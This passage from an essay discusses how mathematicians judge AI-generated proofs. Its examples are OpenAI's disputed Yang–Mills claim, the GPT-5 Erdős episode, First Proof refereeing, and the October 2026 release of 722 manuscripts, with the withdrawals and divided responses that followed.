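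A program could do even less to settle a dispute in October. OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of elementary particles. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they waited to be convinced, then released it after protests. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post by someone who had looked through the material, says that the committee's assessments mainly confirm that the Lean version matches the prose claims, and objects to the claims themselves. OpenAI had described one part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The post replies that a construction with no Higgs field has nothing to do with the Standard Model. Even if every line of the proof is valid, physicists have to judge whether "Standard Model" applies to what it constructs.

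They also have to judge whether a result is new. In an earlier episode, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes the reply of Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems. "Open" on his site meant that he himself did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found correct proofs by other people in existing papers that he had missed.

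In the second round of First Proof, several AI systems answered ten hard mathematical problems, and two or three human referees graded each answer. According to Harvard FAS, the referees could grade a proof as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or unacceptable. For the two middle grades, they also recorded whether the fault was a mathematical mistake or poor citation. An answer can therefore be mathematically correct and still not be a paper that mathematicians will accept. Refereeing work is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April.

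### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to problems in 372 groups. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it promised to record corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. A group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

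The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one because a sign error destroyed its argument and two because they depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives the company's account that an internal audit found the errors, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

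That left 719. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. It also described mathematicians as divided. Michael Douglas, of Harvard, thought a new era had begun. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. There has been no general verdict on the collection, and there may never be one, because it contains so many papers on so many subjects. Specialists will use the results they need and ignore the rest.

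A correct result could also lack most of what collective acceptance involves. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee mentions a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. If nobody can follow a proof, nobody will teach it or build on it, even if Lean has verified every step. Few mathematicians would conclude that the theorem is therefore not true, and a finitist need not either, because mathematicians have accepted the rules that Lean applies.

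Lee also writes that mathematical statements are either true or false, and that mathematicians have for centuries agreed by consensus on which are true. These claims are consistent if consensus is how mathematicians find out. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American*, in remarks that Infobae repeats, that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was talking about errors that nobody had found, in papers that hardly anybody had read, so he was assuming that a proof can be unsound before anybody rejects it.
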